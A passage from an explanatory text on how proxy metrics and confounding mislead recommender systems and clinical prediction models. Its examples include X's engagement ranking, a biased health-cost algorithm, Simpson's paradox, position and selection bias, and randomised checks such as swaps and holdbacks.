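| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

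Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a user argues with a disagreeable post, the system counts the reply as interest, and the feed shows more posts like it.

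The evidence for the loop is much weaker than the evidence for the misalignment. The engagement data contain 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 participants. If 6.8% of those were replies, the correlations for replies are based on only about 65 replies. People can reply only to posts they see, so a feed full of disagreeable posts could produce disagreeable replies even if replies had no influence on the ranking. The paper states that the mechanism still needs a causal test, and Epstein described the study as observational in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

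A second, preregistered study by the same team again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The difference between the parties therefore looks better supported than any claim that the feed works against everyone's values.

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied in a post that the feed no longer favours replies in this way. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. He said that in July X had multiplied the predictor by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

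Bier's account supports the proposed loop better than the 65 or so replies do, because X's staff could change the ranking and see what happened. His figure for the improvement comes from the company, and no outside measurement confirms it. Replies still count for a lot. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* reports a weight of 5 for a predicted reply and 0.5 for a like. The 2024 correlations describe an earlier ranking, and someone would have to repeat the study to find out whether they still hold.

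*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tried the reverse approach, letting users choose how much weight a feed should give to each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, it found that users could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted. The resulting order was almost unrelated to the engagement-based one, with a rank correlation of 0.06 in the paper's summary. Such a feed could also become an echo chamber, a danger Epstein raised with 404 Media.

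### Time spent and survey answers

Defenders of engagement ranking can cite experiments, which are stronger evidence than a survey. Milli and colleagues report that in Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an independent experiment in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement. Defenders can argue that users would not have engaged more if they disliked what the ranking chose.

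The experiments show that the ranking increases engagement, but they can't show why. People would stay longer whether the feed satisfied them or tempted them. In the earlier example of the tempted reader, an A/B test that counted articles would have favoured a change that removed most of the benefit of her visit.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to randomise recommendations and measure something besides engagement. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues did this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They first asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would *ideally* want to, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main study, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and then received one recommendation from the other ten.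 The system chose that article by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal preferences led to different recommendations. Of those who got the article they were predicted to actually want, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who got the article predicted to match their ideal preferences. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, so the later answers include people who had not chosen it.

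| Answer after reading (scale of 1 to 7) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Feels better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Recommendations that got more clicks therefore left people feeling worse off on average. People received recommendations at random, so the difference was an effect of the recommendations. This is the clearest evidence here that choosing recommendations for clicks can deprive users of something they care about. However, the experiment involved a single article and recorded what people said about returning to the service, not whether they would have returned.

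Readers' answers about enjoyment favored the same system as clicks, which complicates any plan to replace engagement with "satisfaction". A company would choose that system if it asked readers whether they enjoyed an article, but the other if it asked whether their time was well spent. Survey answers are themselves a proxy target, and what they measure depends on the question's wording. This applies equally to Meta's surveys about its Reels videos and to the thumbs-up buttons of chat assistants.

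People may also give answers that make them look good. Users in the Twitter audit could have enjoyed angry political tweets but been reluctant to admit it, which would make the figure for stated preference negative even if they weren't dissatisfied. The audit can't rule this out. But participants in the study by Khambatta and colleagues readily said they had enjoyed the less admirable article more, so embarrassment is unlikely to explain everything.

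A person's sincere report of satisfaction can still differ from the platform's goal. Goodrow (2021), in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, wrote that someone may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. In the X study, a mismatch between a person's values and a post's content doesn't necessarily mean that the post was unwelcome, because someone who cares about kindness may want to read about cruelty in the news.

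Besides clicks, platforms can measure retention, which is whether people keep using the service for months. Milli and colleagues note that staff from several platforms agreed that adding predicted survey answers to a ranking can improve retention. If so, the extra time people spend because of engagement ranking does not always lead them to stay in the long run. The companies have published few of the experiments behind this claim, and retention could reflect habit as well as satisfaction.

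### Health costs in place of health

Researchers can check a proxy more directly when they have records of the goal that don't depend on what people say they want. The best-known case comes from American health care, where many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing, closer follow-up and help with appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most.

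*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined widely used software that predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The software used the past year's insurance claims, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. At the large hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost were automatically considered for a care program, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for a decision.

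Costs seemed a sensible stand-in for need, because sick people use more care and every insurer records what it pays. An ordinary check of the model would also have shown no problem. The researchers compared predicted with actual costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and at any given score the two groups had about the same subsequent costs.

Comparing the same scores with patients' health revealed the error. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed that Black patients had less well-controlled blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score.

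The two findings fit together because spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Poorer patients may struggle to travel or take time off work, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust their doctors less. A model that predicts costs accurately will reproduce these differences in spending. It will rank a patient who gets too little care below an equally sick patient who gets enough, although the first may need the extra help more.

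In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the software's threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients selected were equally sick. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This kind of simulation relies on knowing each patient's race and illness, so it measures the bias but doesn't provide a new algorithm. To build one, the researchers trained new models on the same kinds of input and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The software's maker repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black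 patients at a given score by 84%.

The number of chronic conditions in a patient's records is also a proxy. It probably understates need among people with poor access to care, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The true gap may therefore be larger than the recorded one. The laboratory results help, but only for patients who had the tests.

Press reports identified the software as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2021 Obermeyer and others published an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises health organisations to write down what each algorithm should predict and compare this with what it does predict. Under a federal rule issued in 2024, health providers and insurers that receive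 federal money may not discriminate through tools that support decisions about patient care.

Relabelling brought the score closer to need, but a hospital with few places in the programme may care more about benefit. An extra nurse would not help some very sick patients but might help some healthier ones avoid a crisis. To choose by benefit, the hospital would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Its records contain only one of these outcomes for each patient, and its earlier decisions determined which one.

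## How confounding distorts what a model learns from logs

The news site's log has the same limitation as the hospital's records. Each reader saw one headline, and the site's rule influenced which one. If the editors ignore this and add up the rows by headline, the teaser does better on both measures. Of the readers who saw the teaser, 38% clicked and 15.2% had a satisfied read, compared with 16.5% and 13.2% for the plain headline.

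These totals compare different mixes of readers. The teaser's audience was 90% habitual readers, who click more and have more satisfied reads under either headline, while the plain headline's audience was only 10% habitual readers. Among readers of the same type, the teaser still gets more clicks, but the plain headline gets more satisfied reads.

| Readers | Clicks, teaser | Clicks, plain | Satisfied reads, teaser | Satisfied reads, plain |
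|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Habitual | 40% | 30% | 16% | 24% |
| Occasional | 20% | 15% | 8% | 12% |
| Average of the two groups | 30% | 22.5% | 12% | 18% |

The site has equal numbers of habitual and occasional readers, so the last row is the best forecast of what would happen if everyone saw the same headline. With 2,000 readers, the teaser would produce about 240 satisfied reads and the plain headline about 360, compared with 284 in the log. An editor who trusted the totals and gave everyone the teaser would expect 304 satisfied reads but get about 240, fewer than before the change.

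The editors can go wrong by counting clicks or by trusting the totals, and avoiding only one of these mistakes doesn't change their choice.

| | Judged by clicks | Judged by satisfied reads |
|---|---|---|
| Raw totals | Teaser (38% against 16.5%) | Teaser (15.2% against 13.2%) |
| Adjusted for reader type | Teaser (30% against 22.5%) | Plain headline (18% against 12%) |

### Adjustment and Simpson's paradox

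The averages above come from the *adjustment formula*. Write Z for the reader's type, a for a headline and Y for the outcome, such as a satisfied read. Then

E[Y(a)] = Σ P(Z = z) × E[Y | A = a, Z = z]

where the sum runs over the types of reader. The left side is the rate the site would see if every reader got headline a. The formula follows in three steps:

- E[Y(a)] = Σ P(Z = z) × E[Y(a) | Z = z], because an overall average is the weighted average of the groups' averages;
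- E[Y(a) | Z = z] = E[Y(a) | A = a, Z = z], because the site chose headlines at random among readers of one type, so the readers who saw headline a are typical of their type;
- E[Y(a) | A = a, Z = z] = E[Y | A = a, Z = z], because the recorded outcome of a reader who saw headline a is that reader's Y(a).

The raw rate weights the same group rates by the mix of readers who saw each headline. This gives 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 8% = 15.2% for the teaser and 0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 12% = 13.2% for the plain headline. The adjustment formula weights each group by 0.5 for both headlines, which gives 12% for the teaser and 18% for the plain headline.

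The middle step of the derivation is an assumption about how the site chose headlines. It holds in the example because the site's rule used only reader type. If the site had also preferred teasers in the evening, when people have more time to read, the editors would have to adjust for time of day too. The formula also requires *overlap*, which here means that readers of each type sometimes saw each headline. Only 100 habitual readers saw the plain headline, so a large part of its adjusted rate depends on 24 satisfied reads.

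The plain headline has a higher rate of satisfied reads in both groups but a lower rate when the groups are combined. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A well-known real example comes from a comparison of two kinds of treatment for kidney stones. Open surgery had a higher success rate than closed procedures for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%). Yet its overall success rate was lower (78% against 83%) because doctors used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

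Confounding can distort the size of an effect without changing its direction. In the news log, the teaser gets more clicks both before and after adjustment, but its lead shrinks from 21.5 percentage points to 7.5. About two thirds of the apparent effect came from the difference in readers.

The editors can't decide from the numbers alone whether to split the table. Suppose the site had assigned headlines at random, and the two groups were long and short visits instead of habitual and occasional readers. The teaser would then have made visits longer, perhaps because people kept looking for the missing fact. Visit length would be a mediator, and splitting by it would hide part of the teaser's effect. The totals would be the right comparison, and the same figures would favour the teaser even on satisfied reads.

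### Position and popularity

An item's place on the page also affects its clicks. The simplest model of this, which Joachims and colleagues use, treats a click as the result of two events. The user has to examine the item, and the item has to be relevant to that user:

P(click) = P(examined, given its position) × P(relevant)

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates the observed effect of rank by n^(−0.8), where n is the position. If this curve gives the chance that a reader examines an item, readers examine the fifth item 28% as often as the first. An article in fifth place that is relevant to 30% of readers would get clicks from 8.3% of all readers, while an article in first place that is relevant to only 10% would get clicks from 10%. A model trained on the raw click rates would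 keep the less relevant article at the top.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, which is the same in every batch. Dividing each item's click rate by the chance that a user examines it would recover the 30% and the 10%, but the site must first measure those chances, for example by swapping items at random.

Position can also turn a small lead gained by chance into a large one. The simplest recommender in the study by Chaney and colleagues ranks items by their total past interactions and shows every user the same list. Suppose two articles are each relevant to 20% of readers, but one happens to collect 12 early clicks and the other 10. Over the next 1,000 visits, the article in first place gets about 200 clicks and the one in second place about 115. The totals are now 212 and 125, so the lead has grown from 20% to 70%, although the articles are equally relevant. Some sites give recent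 clicks more weight to keep the list from stagnating. This lets new items rise, but items near the top still have an advantage in collecting recent clicks.

### Ratings that users choose to give

Ratings avoid some of the problems of clicks because users state an opinion. But users mostly rate things they chose to watch or buy, and they tend to choose things they like. This is a form of *selection bias*, because favorable opinions are more likely to enter the log than unfavorable ones.

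In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues measured how far this can mislead someone comparing two models. They started with 100,000 ratings of 1,683 films by 944 users, estimated the missing ratings with a model, adjusted those estimates to a realistic spread of stars and treated the completed table as the truth. They then revealed about 5% of it. Four- and five-star ratings were each 64 times as likely to be revealed as one-star ratings, so the revealed ratings had roughly the same mix of stars as the original data.

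They constructed several artificial predictors, including two that made the same number of mistakes and were otherwise correct. One predicted five stars for some films the user would give one star, and the other predicted five stars for some films the user would give four.

| Films wrongly predicted to get five stars | True average error, in stars | Average error on revealed ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
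| One-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 |

The predictor that confuses one-star films with five-star films is about four times worse, but it looks about sixteen times better on the logged ratings. The log contains hardly any one-star ratings, so these mistakes rarely affect the predictor's score. A site that chose this predictor would recommend films its users hate.

Schnabel and colleagues also used two real datasets in which people rated some items they chose and others picked at random. In data from Yahoo's music service, 15,400 users gave over 300,000 ratings to songs they selected, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs. An ordinary model trained on the chosen songs had a mean squared error of 1.891 on the random ones. Inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of rating that rarely appear in the log, reduced this to 0.989.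 In data from a simulated coat shop with 290 customers, the weighting reduced the error only from 1.202 to 1.093.

The two improvements may differ partly because the weights were estimated from different data. For Yahoo, the researchers set aside 5% of the random ratings to estimate how often users would give each number of stars, information the ordinary model did not have. For the coats, they used only facts about the customers and the items, such as age group and colour. The Yahoo result therefore shows the value of a small random sample as well as of weighting.

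*A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) found evidence of selection bias in systems that ask users directly about their tastes, even with only 35 topics to ask about. Correcting for the bias improved predictions.

Chaney and colleagues point out that click logs need different treatment from ratings. A site predicting ratings must correct for people's choice of what to rate, but a site predicting clicks is modeling the choice itself, so it shouldn't correct for it. It must instead separate what users would have chosen anyway from what they chose because the system showed it to them.

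### Models that train on their own choices

Each time a site retrains its model, it becomes harder to separate users' preferences from the influence of its recommendations. A user's preferences are a confounder because they affect both what the system recommends, through past clicks, and what the user clicks now. If the model doesn't account for the influence of its recommendations, it treats clicks that it helped to produce as new evidence of the user's preferences.

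Chaney and colleagues simulated this loop with 100 users, adding ten new items at each step. Each item had a fixed *utility* for each user, meaning the benefit that user would get from it. At each step, users chose one item based on what they knew of its utility and how high the system ranked it. In one version, the system showed new items in random order for 50 steps, trained once, and ran for another 50. In the other, it started training after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

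The researchers measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had used by the number at least one had used. If two people have each read ten articles and five are the same, they score 5/15, or about 0.33. People with similar tastes should see similar things, so the researchers compared each pair's score with its score under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true utilities.

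After a single round of training, users' behaviour became slightly more similar than ideal, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than ideal, and this excess kept growing without a corresponding gain in utility for users. When the researchers paired users at random instead, the popularity recommender had the largest effect, as expected, since it gives everyone the same list.

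Users with lower utility tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. This is an association, and the convergence may not have caused the lower utility. A model with few dimensions may represent unusual tastes poorly, which could cause both.

The study shows that the loop can have these effects, but not how large they are on real sites. On average, its users already knew 98% of an item's utility, so recommendations could add little information, which may partly explain why the users gained so little. Their tastes also stayed fixed, whereas in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model clicks change opinions, so the loop alters the users as well as the log. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, includes a version of the experiment that other researchers can build on.

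When researchers compare recommenders on an old log, the results are also biased towards systems that resemble the one that produced it. Chaney and colleagues cite MovieLens, a film site whose public ratings researchers use heavily. The site recommends films by *collaborative filtering*, which predicts a person's taste from the behaviour of similar people, so other collaborative filters will probably do well on its data. A new method could appear worse simply because users rarely saw the films it would have recommended.

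### Confounding in a complete log

A team can create a hidden confounder in a recommender by leaving a stored feature out of training, even though the system's own software made every past choice and could have stored everything it used. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), by Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo, shows this with a story about a team that retrains its click model every night on that day's log. The log holds two features of each user, x₁ and x₂, and both can affect clicks.

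- **Day 0.** The system picks items at random. That night the team trains a model that uses only x₁. Ignoring x₂ is harmless because x₂ did not influence what anyone saw.
- **Day 1.** The system shows each user the item with the highest predicted click rate for that user's x₁, apart from a small share of random choices. Clicks rise. The team trains the next model on both features, which is also sound.
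- **Day 2.** The system chooses items by x₁ and x₂, and clicks rise again. The team decides that x₂ isn't worth the extra engineering and goes back to training on x₁ alone, as it did on Day 0.
- **Day 3.** The new model picks the wrong item for some users, and the click rate falls. Only x₁ influenced the day's choices, so that night's training is sound again.
- **Days 4 and 5.** The click rate recovers.

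The team used the same training method after Day 0 and after Day 2, but the logs differed. On Day 2, x₂ influenced both what users saw and whether they clicked, which made it a confounder.

An invented example shows why this can reduce clicks. Half of a site's readers are football fans. A football article would get clicks from 40% of fans and 5% of other readers, and a budget article from 30% of fans and 20% of others. A system that knows who is a fan shows each group its better article and gets a click rate of 30%. Apart from the few random choices, its log records the football article only with fans, at a 40% click rate, and the budget article only with other readers, at 20%. If the team drops the fan feature and trains a new model on this log, the model will show everybody the football article and get a click rate of 22.5%, when the budget article would have got 25%.

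The team could avoid the error with the adjustment formula by training a model on both features and then, for each value of x₁, averaging the predicted click rates over the values of x₂ found among users with that x₁. Merkov and colleagues expect engineers to dislike this because it requires a larger click model and a model of how x₂ varies with x₁, just to remove a feature they wanted to stop using.

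The researchers simulated the story with five possible values for each feature, ten items to choose from and 400,000 samples. The click rate dropped on Day 3 and recovered on Day 4. Waiting worked because each model trained on only the previous day's log. A team that trained on a month of logs would have to wait until the affected days were no longer in the training data.

Waiting doesn't correct the distortion during an A/B test whose two versions share a log. Suppose version A uses x₁, version B uses both features, and each retrains every night on all users' data. Version B keeps adding rows in which x₂ determined what people saw, and A keeps learning from them without x₂. In a second simulation, A's click rate stayed lower throughout the test. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison of the two versions as they operate during the test. But A would do better running alone, so the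 test exaggerates the benefit of adding x₂. Training each version only on its own users' data removed the problem in the simulation, but gave each model a smaller sample.

Companies also divide the work among several models. An online shop may rank products by the probability of a click multiplied by the probability of a sale after a click, with a separate team modeling each. Because most people never click, the sales team has fewer examples and may sensibly use fewer features. But the click model's extra features also influence which products people see, so they can confound the sales model. By this argument, adding a feature to one model improves that model but harms the others unless they get it too.

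The simulations show that these practices can cause confounding, but they don't support the word "pervasive" in the paper's title. Merkov and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their claim about how common the problem is is informed speculation. They reason that avoiding it takes discipline and that no published work describes companies doing so. Companies seldom publish such details, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence. The loss would also vary from site to site, since dropping a feature that barely affects clicks would make little difference.

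### Asthma and pneumonia

In medicine, a model can mislead because doctors acted on what they knew about their patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the standard example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home.

Neural networks were the best at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) But another method in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with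 pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have taken away the care that made patients with asthma look safe. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired that error, but they worried more about similar ones they couldn't see. For instance, intensive treatment might also have led a network to rate pregnant women as low risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could find the coefficient responsible and change it.

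Caruana and colleagues returned to data from 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They fitted a model that adds together a separate curve for each feature and terms for a few pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect each part. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspected the same explanation.

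A test on held-out patients would not have exposed the error, because those patients had received the same kind of care. Learning the asthma pattern would even have improved a model's score.

Asthma led doctors to give more intensive care, and that care improved survival, so care was a mediator between the two. People often call this confounding, but intensive care is not a common cause of asthma and survival. The model could correctly predict how often asthmatic patients died under the treatment they received and still be useless for deciding whom to send home, because that decision depends on a different potential outcome, survival without hospital care. Asthma is a confounder, however, when estimating how much intensive care helps, since it affects both the care patients get and the danger they are in.

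*Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) uses that term for treatment that begins after the prediction but before the outcome. Doctors often read a predicted risk as the risk without treatment, but the data reflect whatever treatment patients went on to receive. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* describes the same problem with the 4C mortality score, which doctors used widely for Covid-19 patients in hospital. The score estimates the risk of death given the treatments in use when it was developed.

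Hidden treatment can sometimes be detected in the data. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* examined pneumonia records from 1989 and found that the risk of death jumped at certain levels of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove. The danger from the illness itself probably rises smoothly, so a jump suggests that doctors treated patients differently on either side of a threshold. When treatment depends on a yes-or-no fact such as asthma, there is no such jump, so someone with medical knowledge has to notice that the model's result is implausible.

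Caruana and colleagues suggest correcting the error by deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the data can't show by how much. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which would also improve their survival and might continue to do so if hospitals sent them home. The dataset's 46 features cover patients' history, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not the treatment that followed. Recording treatment might not have been enough either, because too few asthmatic patients went without intensive care to estimate reliably how they would fare at home.

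## Causal checks: graphs, randomisation and tests for hidden confounding

The pneumonia researchers caught the asthma error because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. Patterns in a recommender's log are seldom odd enough for anyone to notice, so analysts need checks that don't depend on luck. They can start by drawing a causal graph, which takes little effort. Randomising a small part of what users see is more reliable, and where a site can't do that, an accident may have varied what users saw in a similar way. Analysts can also test for signs of an unrecorded cause, or calculate how strong it would have to be to change the answer.

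### Choosing what to adjust for

A path in a causal graph is any route between two variables along the arrows, including against their direction. One path connects the news site's headlines to its satisfied reads through reader type:

headline ← reader type → satisfied read

This is a *back-door path*, meaning one that begins with an arrow into the action. It would make satisfied reads differ between the two headlines even if the headlines had no effect. In 1995 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a rule for removing such associations. By his *back-door rule*, adjusting for a set of variables recovers the effect if

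- the set contains no consequence of the action, and
- the set blocks every back-door path.

Adjusting for a common cause, or for a link in a chain of causes, blocks the path it lies on. A *collider*, a variable where two arrows on the path meet, blocks the path until the analyst adjusts for it.

In the example log, adjusting for reader type is enough. The hour of the visit would open another back-door path if it affected both the choice of headline and how easily readers were satisfied. If it affected only the choice of headline, the editors could ignore it, because adjusting for it would make their estimate noisier without removing any bias.

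Analysts often break the first condition by comparing satisfaction only among people who clicked. The click is a consequence of the headline, though the comparison seems natural because nobody can judge an article without opening it. Suppose a site randomly assigns 2,000 readers to two headlines for another article, 1,000 to each. In each group, 200 readers are keen on the subject and 800 are casual, but the log doesn't record which. Of those who open the article, 90% of keen readers and 50% of casual ones find it worth reading, whichever headline they saw.

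| | Plain headline | Teaser |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keen readers who click | 100 | 100 |
| Casual readers who click | 40 | 200 |
| Satisfied reads | 110 | 190 |
| Satisfied reads per click | 79% | 63% |
| Satisfied reads per showing | 11% | 19% |

Among clickers, the teaser looks worse. Yet it made no reader less satisfied with the article, and it produced 80 more satisfied reads. Its clickers were less satisfied on average only because it drew in more casual readers. In the graph, the click is a collider:

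headline → click ← keenness → satisfaction

Keeping only the clickers opens this path. Randomising the headlines doesn't help, because the analyst discards the other readers after the randomisation.

The same mistake distorts the running example less. Among clickers, the plain headline looks twice as good as the teaser, but its adjusted rate of satisfied reads is only 1.5 times the teaser's. Surveys can introduce the mistake without anyone noticing. Kuaishou's satisfaction question reaches only people who keep watching, so if a new ranking changes which people keep watching, the average answer could change even if nobody's opinion of any video does.

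An analyst draws the graph from knowledge of the system, and several graphs can fit the same log. The arrows into the action are the easiest to get right, since the team can read the code that chose the items. The team must also have kept every feature the code used, as the Criteo simulations showed.

### Randomising a little

Random assignment removes every arrow into the action, including those from causes missing from the graph. But randomising every choice would spoil the product, so sites randomise only a few. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Netflix would lose 16% of its engagement if it recommended titles at random.

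Swapping positions is one of the easiest methods. On a small share of visits, the site randomly decides, with equal probability, whether to swap the articles its model ranked first and fifth. Each article then spends about half of those visits in each position, so the articles in the two positions are equally relevant on average. If they get clicks on 20% of showings in first place and 5.6% in fifth, readers examine the fifth position 28% as often as the first. The site can use this ratio to correct click rates from its ordinary log. The method assumes that position affects only whether readers look at an article. If readers also trust whatever comes first, the ratio reflects both attention and trust.

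Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) report in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that engineers at Microsoft's search engine Bing applied this idea by randomising the positions of the top-ranked ads to learn the effect of position.

A site can also insert random items into a feed. In KuaiRand, a public log from Kuaishou, the system occasionally replaced a randomly chosen video in a user's list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The company has not disclosed how often it did this. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used these insertions in *When Category Means Move* to audit a common business report, the average engagement of each content category. They restricted the ordinary log and the random one to the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, over 17 days in 2022.

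On average, people watched 34% of a video the recommender had chosen and 13% of one inserted at random. The average gap across the 38 categories was 19 percentage points, mostly because people watched more of the recommended videos overall. After removing that overall difference, the average error was 5 points. The recommended and random logs ranked the categories similarly by watch time, with a correlation of 0.78 and seven of the top ten categories in common. Their rankings by clicks were much less similar, with a correlation of 0.44.

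As a simple adjustment, the researchers then subtracted each user's average from that user's figures, so that people who watch everything to the end would not inflate the categories they see most. They also added the overall average from the random log. Together these steps reduced the average gap from 19 points to 4, but nearly all of the improvement came from adding the random log's average. Apart from the difference in overall level, the error fell only from 4.9 points to 3.9. The ranking by watch time hardly changed, and the ranking by clicks moved slightly further from the random log's ranking.

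Adjusting for users can't correct for how well the system matches people with videos, or for which videos it shows within a category. Zhang and colleagues calculated that 73% of the average gap came from people watching the same videos for longer in the ordinary log, and the other 27% from the ordinary feed showing a different mix of videos within each category. They don't treat these shares as causal effects, because the logs could also differ in item position, time of day and the user's mood, and KuaiRand doesn't record position.

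A small amount of random data was more useful than the adjustment. The researchers measured each category's gap between the two logs from 22 to 30 April, then used those gaps to correct the ordinary averages for 1 to 8 May. This reduced the average error from 18.5 points to 2.5, while applying the same correction to every category reduced it to 5.3. The test covers about a week on one app and includes only users who appeared in both logs.

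Neither log measures the value of a category in itself. The ordinary average would mislead a manager deciding whether to buy more cooking videos if it mostly reflected how well the system finds people who like cooking. The random average could also mislead, because the system would send new cooking videos to those people too. To measure the effect of more cooking videos, the company would have to add some for a random group of users.

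Athey and colleagues point out that recommenders and chatbots often draw their output at random from a set of possibilities, so each draw is in effect an unplanned experiment on one person. They propose recording an item that the system could have shown but didn't, along with its probability relative to the item shown. This would help with confounding that is hard to adjust for. For example, a chatbot may give more facts to people asking about homework than to people asking about relationships, and the homework group may also use it more. Facts and engagement would then be correlated even if facts had no effect on the people asking about relationships. With the extra records, an analyst can compare answers that the same request could have produced. This comparison estimates the effect of answers with more facts as the system writes them, including the effect of anything else that tends to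 accompany the facts.

### What an A/B test leaves open

Swaps and insertions randomise single items, while an A/B test randomises a whole version of the system. An A/B test deals with confounding better than any adjustment, but it shows only the effect on the chosen metric. If the news site tested its two headlines on 1,000 readers each, it could expect about 300 clicks on the teaser and 225 on the plain headline, a difference nearly four times its standard error. The test would be fair and the result statistically convincing, but editors who chose the teaser because of it would get a third fewer satisfied reads than with the plain headline.

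The usual test of one or two weeks is also too short to show whether disappointed users leave. Netflix runs some longer tests, called holdbacks. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 8.56 million subscribers that lasted 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other group received every improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones.

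A holdback measures the combined effect of a series of changes, which can differ from the sum of the effects found in separate tests. The result still depends on the choice of metric, and this holdback counted plays, not satisfaction. Sixty days may also be too short to learn whether people keep paying, and measuring long-term outcomes is a separate problem.

An A/B test can also go wrong through *interference*, where the version one person gets affects what happens to someone else. Suppose a booking site has 100 rooms and 200 visitors. Under the old ranking, half of all visitors want to book, which is just enough to fill the rooms. Under a new ranking, 70% want to book. In a test with 100 visitors per version, 120 people compete for the 100 rooms. If each has the same chance of getting one, about 58 bookings come from the new version and 42 from the old.

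In the test, the new ranking appears to raise bookings by 40% because people who saw it took rooms that the other group would have booked. If the site gave it to everyone, 140 people would want the 100 rooms, and the site would still make 100 bookings.

News articles don't sell out, but readers in the two groups can still affect each other by sharing and commenting. The groups can also affect each other when both versions are trained on a shared log, as in the Criteo simulation, or when writers change what they produce. A site can reduce this interference by randomising whole cities or communities instead of individuals, if people mostly affect others in the same place. This leaves far fewer units to compare, so the test needs to be larger or longer to detect the same effect.

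### Amazon clicks that would have happened anyway

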